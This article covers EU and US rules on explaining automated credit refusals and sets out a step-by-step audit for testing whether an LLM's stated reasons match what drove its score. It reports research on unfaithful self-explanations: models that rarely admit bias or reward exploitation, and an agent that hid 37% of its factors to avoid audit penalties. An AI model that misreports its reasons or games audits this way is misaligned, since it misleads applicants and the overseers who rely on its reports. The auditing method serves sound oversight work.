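The GDPR gives customers a right to information about their data. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation does not define this phrase, but the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a credit score.

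An Austrian mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had calculated her score, the company said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this answer did not enable her to understand the score, and a second court in Vienna had to decide what the company must disclose.

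The Vienna court also wanted CK to be able to check whether the company's account was true. Its expert proposed that the company disclose the data used for each factor, the formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her verify these, the company would also list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This resembles an audit that checks a stated reason against the system's results for other people.

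According to the Court of Justice's press release on its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The ruling's own wording, quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, also refers to the procedure used to reach "a specific result, such as a credit profile". A general description of how credit scores work would therefore not meet the requirement.

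An unfaithful self-explanation should fail this test because it describes a procedure that the lender did not apply. The case did not involve an LLM, so this is an inference. If the invented applicant lived in Vienna and learned only that her debt ratio was high, she would not know that the lender had used her card utilisation or how much it mattered. However, the ruling does not require a ranked list of reasons, so an explanation that covered both factors without comparing them might be acceptable.

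The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to explain to what extent a change in the person's data would have changed the result. To give this counterfactual explanation, the lender would have to run the model on the changed record rather than rely on SHAP values or the LLM's own suggestion. A table of 21 SHAP values might also be too hard for a customer to understand.

A company that considers the information protected as a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This could be difficult for a lender that rents an LLM from another company and knows little about how the model works.

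Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling within two weeks.

The right is narrower than the US one because it covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Automatically refusing an application that scores below 0.50 would qualify. Having an employee confirm the score does not necessarily exempt the lender, because the Court held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Decisions by a loan officer who genuinely reconsiders each application are probably not covered.

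### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its main duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, including those in Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027.

Article 13, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system, here the lender. The system's developer must meet this requirement, which concerns what the lender can understand, not what the customer receives. A developer that offered the LLM's own explanations for interpreting its scores would be taking a risk if those explanations were unfaithful, because the lender would then misinterpret the output.

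Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A plausible but wrong explanation makes both harder. Adding a loan officer to oversee the system would not take it out of the high-risk category, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

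*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on a high-risk system's output and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it would matter most when a human makes the final decision and the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply.

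An explanation that leaves out card utilisation hardly gives the main elements of the applicant's refusal, so an unfaithful reason would probably fail under this article too. However, the article does not contain the word "accurate", and its text gives a regulator weaker grounds for objecting than Regulation B does.

It is less clear who can use Article 86 now. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, the amended Act has a transitional clause under which the Act covers operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date.

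Read literally, that clause exempts a lender from Article 86 if its scoring system is already running in December 2026, unless the lender makes a significant change to the system after 2 December 2027. Replacing the underlying LLM might count as such a change. A court could read the provisions differently, but a compliance officer should not assume that customers can already rely on Article 86, or that the exemption will still apply after later upgrades.

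### Guidance for bank supervisors

For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

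The guidance briefly mentions interpretability, stating that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical when a validator cannot easily assess a model's theory. It does not name a method or set a standard for explaining individual decisions. The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing rapidly. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, interprets the exclusion to mean that generative AI remains subject to the risk management expected of banks in general.

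SR 26-2 has no rule that an unfaithful self-explanation would breach. When a conventional model makes the credit decision and an LLM writes the reason, the guidance covers the credit model but not the LLM, although the customer sees only the LLM's text. A bank that validated only the credit model would follow the guidance but could still send notices that violate Regulation B.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. The agencies announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

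Supervisors elsewhere have addressed explanations more directly, though often without binding rules. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 principles for AI in finance, firms should explain to customers, on request, what data they used in a decision and how the data affected it. An explanation that named the wrong data would not meet this principle. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in a Bank for International Settlements paper, suggest that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in exchange for better performance if banks manage the risks. That could suit an internal model for forecasting losses, but customers would still have a legal right to accurate reasons.

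### Can current methods meet these duties?

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that current methods cannot satisfy the rules on explaining LLM-based financial systems. They examine frameworks from the EU, US, UK, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bank for International Settlements, and call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". If they are right, a lender could not lawfully let an LLM refuse loans in places where the rules are binding.

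One of their arguments is that exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute when every token is a feature, since a prompt of 300 tokens has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. But a lender needs to know which facts about the applicant mattered, not which tokens, and estimators avoid the exponential calculation. The estimates must still be accurate enough to identify the principal reasons. None of these rules requires SHAP, so the difficulty of calculating it exactly cannot make compliance impossible.

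Guo and colleagues also point out that LIME can rank features differently when an analyst repeats it on the same input. That is a good reason not to base a notice on a single run, but it does not rule out compliance, because Regulation B already accepts two methods that can rank the same applicant's reasons differently. A lender could repeat the analysis and check whether the same few factors keep appearing, and if they do not, it has no reliable reason to give.

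Their strongest evidence is against self-explanations. They cite experiments in which only one of 426 biased outputs mentioned the bias, and others in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward mentioned this less than 2% of the time. The first figure matches the 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. Newer models have mentioned planted hints far more often, and such hints are a poor proxy for credit factors. The results still support the view that a lender should check an LLM's stated reason before sending it to a customer.

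Whether checking is enough depends on what the law means by an accurate reason. If "the procedure and principles actually applied" refers to the computation inside the LLM, nobody can currently describe it fully, and the position paper's conclusion would hold. If it refers to which data affected the result and how, a lender can investigate that by changing the data and rerunning the model. The Court of Justice's suggestion about changes in the person's data fits the second reading better. So does Regulation B, which requires lenders to state the principal factors but not to explain how or why they mattered.

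Guo and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem by noting that 72% of UK financial firms use AI and that US consumers owe more than $5 trillion in credit for which lenders would have to explain adverse decisions. Neither figure measures how many lenders let an LLM make credit decisions. Many lenders use conventional models, for which the accepted methods of choosing reasons work well.

They call for either major advances in explaining LLMs or limits on deployment that match what current methods can do. Regulation B already implies such a limit for individual lenders. If repeated tests on the refused applicant's record cannot establish whether utilisation or the debt ratio was a principal reason, the lender cannot send an accurate notice. It would then need to base the decision on a model whose reasons it can identify, such as the scorecard, but could still use an LLM to help write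 the letter.

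## How a reviewer can test a stated reason

The five steps below combine the methods described so far. No regulator or published paper prescribes them. The closest published version is the test by Pawar and colleagues in which LLMs matched clients with financial advisers.

### Step 1: fix the claim

A stated reason such as "high debt-to-income ratio" can mean that the ratio lowered the applicant's score, that it was a main reason for the refusal, or that a lower ratio would have got her approved. Rerunning her record with a lower ratio tests whether the ratio affected the score and whether lowering it would have changed the decision. To call it a main reason, the reviewer must also compare it with other factors. Before running any test, the reviewer should write down which claim is being tested and whether it concerns one decision or the model in general.

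The test applies only to one version of the model and to the exact prompt the lender normally uses, including any request for reasons.

### Step 2: repeat the decision and the explanation

The reviewer then runs the unchanged record five times. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between identical runs, the averages of two sets of five such runs will differ by less than about 0.04 in 95% of cases. The reviewer might therefore count a change of 0.05 or more in the average as material.

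A stated reason can be false even if the model gives identical answers on repeated runs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* points out that a model with its randomness turned off can repeat the same mistake every time. AlMarri and colleagues therefore recommend also varying the order of the features, the punctuation between them and their descriptions. If reordering the features moves the score as much as changing the debt ratio does, the reviewer cannot isolate the effect of the ratio.

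The stated reason may vary more than the score. Pawar and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name their top three factors for the same client. When the models chose their own wording, 93% of the positions in the top three changed between runs, compared with 24% when they had to pick from a fixed list of field names. Some of that drop occurs because a fixed list removes paraphrases. A fixed list makes testing easier, but the reviewer should still test the sentence already in the applicant's file, since a new run may produce a different reason.

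### Step 3: change the named factor, then an unnamed one

Next, the reviewer sets the stated main factor to a neutral value, such as the median among applicants who only just passed, and runs the record five more times. Suppose the invented applicant's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.47 when her debt ratio is changed from 27% to 18%, and from 0.40 to 0.58 when her card utilisation is changed from 92% to 50%. Both factors counted against her, but only the change in utilisation raises her score above the cut-off of 0.50.

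The replacement value affects the result. When Pawar and colleagues gave the top-named field the most different value available, the recommendation changed 57% of the time, compared with 41% when they used a similar value. The reviewer should therefore choose the values in advance and repeat some tests with a second value. Linked fields, such as card utilisation and card balance, may have to change together to keep the record consistent.

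Pawar and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping one field and replacing the other 17 with "unknown". The two tests ranked the named fields differently, with average correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35 depending on the model. The reverse test is less suitable for refusals, because an LLM may refuse a nearly blank application whichever field remains.

Checking only the named factors would miss omissions, and it could also reward them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse a model that reports an influence p for each factor and loses points when an audit disagrees. If changing a factor really alters the answer with probability Δ, and the auditor tries n changes, the expected penalty for that factor is

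(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

An honest report (p = Δ) removes the first term of the penalty but not the second, which comes from noise in the audit. With Δ = 0.5 and three changes, an honest report still receives a penalty of 0.083. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, the auditor never checks a factor reported as zero, so that factor adds no penalty.

A simulated agent that maximised its points under this rule hid 37% of the factors. When the auditor spread 10% of the checks over all factors regardless of the report, the agent reported about 98% of them truthfully. Real LLMs followed the same incentives when they were shown the payoffs, but much less when they had to work them out themselves. An ordinary credit model is therefore unlikely to be hiding factors to do well in an audit. The risk is greater if a vendor tunes its model to pass the lender's tests.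 A reviewer can give every factor some chance of being checked by picking one unnamed factor at random for each refusal.

### Step 4: compute attributions on a small sample

Changing one factor at a time misses effects that depend on several factors together, which Shapley values include. Attributions can also suggest which unnamed factors to test next. But one attribution method is not enough. The US research organisation FinRegLab (2022) tested tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on credit underwriting models, and found that none performed best at every task. FinRegLab (2023) adds that reviewers can evaluate such tools without knowing the true explanation, and that some tools reliably identify the important features. These findings don't show that the tools work on LLMs.

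A reasonable minimum is to run two attribution methods, such as SHAP and occlusion, each with two sets of background data. The two comparison groups in Regulation B's commentary, applicants who just passed and all applicants, are natural choices for these sets. For 20 loans with 21 features and five background records per set, SHAP takes 17,600 model calls across both sets, based on AlMarri and colleagues' estimate of 440 per loan, and occlusion takes about 4,200.

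### Step 5: record each disagreement and its likely cause

The table lists five explanations for a disagreement between the stated reason and the attributions, with a further test for each.

| Likely cause | What the reviewer sees | Further test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrue stated reason | Changing the stated factor does nothing, and all attributions favour another factor | Try several values of the stated factor, alone and with related fields | The score moves only when the other factor changes |
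| Unstable attribution | The top factor depends on the method or background | Repeat with new random orders, then change only the background | The top factor changes again for the same record |
| Correlated features | Two related fields each have little effect alone | Change both together | The score moves much more than the separate changes suggest |
| Several sufficient reasons | No single change reverses the refusal | Change the stated factor and an unrelated strong factor together | The refusal is reversed only when both change |
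| Different questions | The reason is a general statement about borrowers, or the attribution uses another output | Ask again about this applicant, using the same output and comparison group | The disagreement disappears |

When a reviewer changes two fields together, the result is similar whether the fields are correlated or each is a sufficient reason for the decision. The lender's data can help the reviewer tell these cases apart. For example, LendingClub's grade and sub-grade always change together, so they record the same reason twice. A recent bankruptcy and a low income are different reasons, even if either is enough for a refusal.

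*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing of a refusal with several sufficient reasons. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact rules it out. An LLM explains the refusal by citing only the assets. The reason is true, but the family would still be refused if a removal test changed only the assets. In six of the seven rule systems tested, correcting one true reason almost never reversed a refusal that had several. The LLMs were explaining written rules, not their own decisions, but a credit model's refusal can also have several sufficient reasons. A reviewer can reduce the problem by recording the score as well as the decision, because the score may rise even when the applicant remains below the cut-off.

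Asking a second LLM whether the reasons are correct is a poor substitute for these tests. In the same study, LLM judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations at least four out of five for correctness, and their ratings barely distinguished explanations that could lead to approval from those that could not. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge separated the two groups almost perfectly, while the weakest did only moderately well. These judges were given the rules, but an LLM that scores loans from a prompt has no written rules for a judge to consult.

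### A sample of 200 refusals

Suppose a reviewer draws 200 loan refusals at random and runs three versions of each record five times: the original, one with the stated main factor neutralised, and one with a random unnamed factor neutralised. This takes 200 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 calls. At 440 calls per record, SHAP would take 88,000.

The invented results count how often the score rose by at least 0.05:

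| | Unnamed factor raises the score | Unnamed factor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated factor raises the score | 11 | 109 | 120 |
| Stated factor does not | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Neutralising the stated factor raised the score in 120 cases, or 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. Neutralising the unnamed factor raised it in only 10%. The lender can conclude that the stated reasons contain information about its model's decisions, but not that they are accurate enough to send out unchecked, since 40% of them showed no material effect in the test.

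The share of false reasons may be lower than 40%, because in some of the 80 cases a correlated feature or a second sufficient reason may have kept the score low. The nine refusals in which only the unnamed factor mattered are the best place to start looking for false reasons.

The 120 passes do not show that the stated factor was the main one either. Each record has 20 unnamed factors, and one picked at random mattered 10% of the time, so an average of two unnamed factors per refusal counted materially against the applicant. To find them, the reviewer could neutralise each of the 21 factors in turn. Running each version five times, including the original, takes 110 calls per refusal, or 22,000 for the sample, which is a quarter of the number SHAP needs. Three runs would take fewer calls, and Zhang and colleagues found little benefit beyond five.

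A further control would show whether the LLM's stated reasons are specific to each decision. The reviewer neutralises the same textbook factor, such as the debt ratio, in all 200 records. If that also raises the score in about 60% of cases, the stated reasons are no better at identifying what lowered the score than a single reason given to every applicant. This adds at most 1,000 calls.

The 60% rate applies only to refusals by this model version with this prompt and these neutral values. The estimate is also much less precise for subgroups. If only 20 refusals cite the purpose of the loan and 12 of them pass, the rate is still 60%, but the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. For any one applicant, the lender has to look at that applicant's test results.

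Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, so they would object to this procedure. Their objection is reasonable if the lender wants to know how the LLM reasoned. But the procedure tests a narrower claim, that the score changes when the named fact changes, and this can be true or false regardless of how the LLM reasoned.

### When to deploy, according to AlMarri and colleagues

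In their December 2025 paper, AlMarri and colleagues set out conditions for using LLMs that score financial records without training examples. They would allow pilots in three situations:

- the lender has little data and conventional tree-based models perform poorly
- the task is low-stakes triage
- the LLM provides one input to a combined model, with an independent conventional baseline and regular audits

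They advise against deployment without safeguards if any of these apply:

- the decision has legal or regulatory consequences, as in credit, hiring or anti-money-laundering checks
- the use requires faithful explanations of individual features
- the output is highly sensitive to the format of the prompt
- the model fails tests of its probabilities or explanations
- the lender has no monitoring or fallback plan

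The refused applicant's loan meets the first two conditions against deployment, whatever the later tests find. The list has no numerical thresholds, so a lender still has to decide what counts as high sensitivity or a failed test. The researchers' own evidence for combined models is also weak. In AlMarri and colleagues' October paper, combining LightGBM with Gemma lowered LightGBM's ROC-AUC from 0.73 to 0.70. Stronger LLMs may predict better, but lenders would still need accurate reasons.

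### Four remedies and their costs

A lender whose LLM gives unreliable reasons has several options. The calls in the table assume 21 features and five runs of each version.

| Remedy | Main cost | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep self-explanations out of official records | The lender needs another source of reasons | It may lose clues to faults in the model |
| Label them as unverified | Almost none | The label does not make a wrong reason right |
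| Write reasons from tested factors | About 110 calls per refusal | Results depend on the replacement values, and single changes miss interactions |
| Let an interpretable model decide and use the LLM to extract data | Past loans, skilled staff and checks on the extraction | The model may ignore useful information in text, and extraction errors become inputs |

Keeping self-explanations out of the official file prevents staff from copying them into notices. But they may reveal faults, and they can help choose which features to test, as in Ellmer. The lender could keep them in a separate test log.

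Warning labels may suit internal drafts, but they are a weak safeguard elsewhere because a busy loan officer can ignore them and a customer cannot check the stated reason. If a lender must give accurate reasons, adding a warning does not meet that duty.

Writing reasons from tested factors addresses the problem directly, but at 10,000 refusals a month it would take 1.1 million calls. The wording also needs checks, because LLMs can reverse the direction of an effect even when they have the correct figures. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes one such check for written attributions, in which the baseline, the cited contributions and a remainder must add up to the stated prediction, and every number in the text must be traceable to the calculation.

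Arunkumar V also recommends building explanations from the decision function. When three small models were given every reason for a refusal, on average 95% of their explanations named enough facts to make approval possible. But software had calculated those reasons exactly from written rules, whereas a lender can only estimate the reasons behind an LLM's score.

For consumer loans, an interpretable model looks like the best option. The LLM could extract income and debt figures from payslips and bank statements, and staff could check them against the documents. A scorecard would then make the decision and supply the reasons. If the LLM misreads an income, the explanation will accurately describe a decision based on the wrong figure, so the applicant should be able to see and correct the extracted data.

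AlMarri and colleagues call LightGBM a transparent and interpretable baseline, but they used SHAP to explain it too. A LightGBM model would take much less work to test than an LLM, but a scorecard is easier to explain. A lender with few past loans may be unable to build either one well.

### What the audit file should contain

Another reviewer should be able to repeat the test from the file alone. It should contain:

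- the claim under test, the filed reason in its original wording and the score and decision it explains
- the record exactly as the model received it, with the full prompt, model version, date and settings
- the output of every run, including failed runs and answers the software could not read
- the neutral values, the threshold for a material change and the date on which the reviewer chose them
- the attribution methods, software versions, background data, random seeds and results
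- each disagreement, its likely cause, the further test and what the lender did about it

The reviewer should also record the test's limits in the file. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLM hiring systems, is a useful example. It checks whether the assessments are consistent with the résumé and the permissions in force, and states that it does not establish whether they represent the model's internal computation.

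### When a vendor limits access

A lender that rents its LLM may be unable to carry out parts of the procedure:

| What the vendor withholds | What the lender cannot do |
|---|---|
| Internal states | Use integrated gradients or activation patching |
| Token probabilities | Use CC-SHAP, or detect shifts too small to change the written score |
| Control over randomness | Reduce the noise except by averaging more runs |
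| A fixed model version | Reproduce an old decision after an update |
| The full prompt | Rule out hidden instructions or extra data as the cause |
| The score | Detect effects that do not reverse the decision |
| Permission to submit altered records | Carry out Steps 3 and 4 |

Some of these limits only increase the number of model calls a test needs. Arunkumar V had no control over the randomness of the leading commercial models tested, so collected five answers to each prompt. If the noise in a lender's scores doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, the lender would need 20 runs instead of five for the same precision, and the sample of 200 refusals would take 12,000 calls instead of 3,000.

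Losing the score is more serious, because the reviewer then cannot tell a real but secondary reason from an irrelevant one. Neutralising the applicant's debt ratio raised her score from 0.40 to 0.47, but a system that returned only "refuse" would have given the same answer both times.

If the lender is not allowed to submit altered records, it can only compare past applicants, who usually differ in many ways at once. It can still look for contradictions, such as a stated reason that does not match the applicant's record, but it cannot test by experiment whether the reason affected the score.

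Banks must understand the design, data and performance of the models they buy, even when proprietary parts limit access, according to Forvis Mazars' *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026). The interagency guidance does not cover generative AI, so a bank cannot rely on it to obtain test access to an LLM. Before signing the contract, the bank should negotiate the right to submit altered records, see the scores and keep a fixed version of the model.
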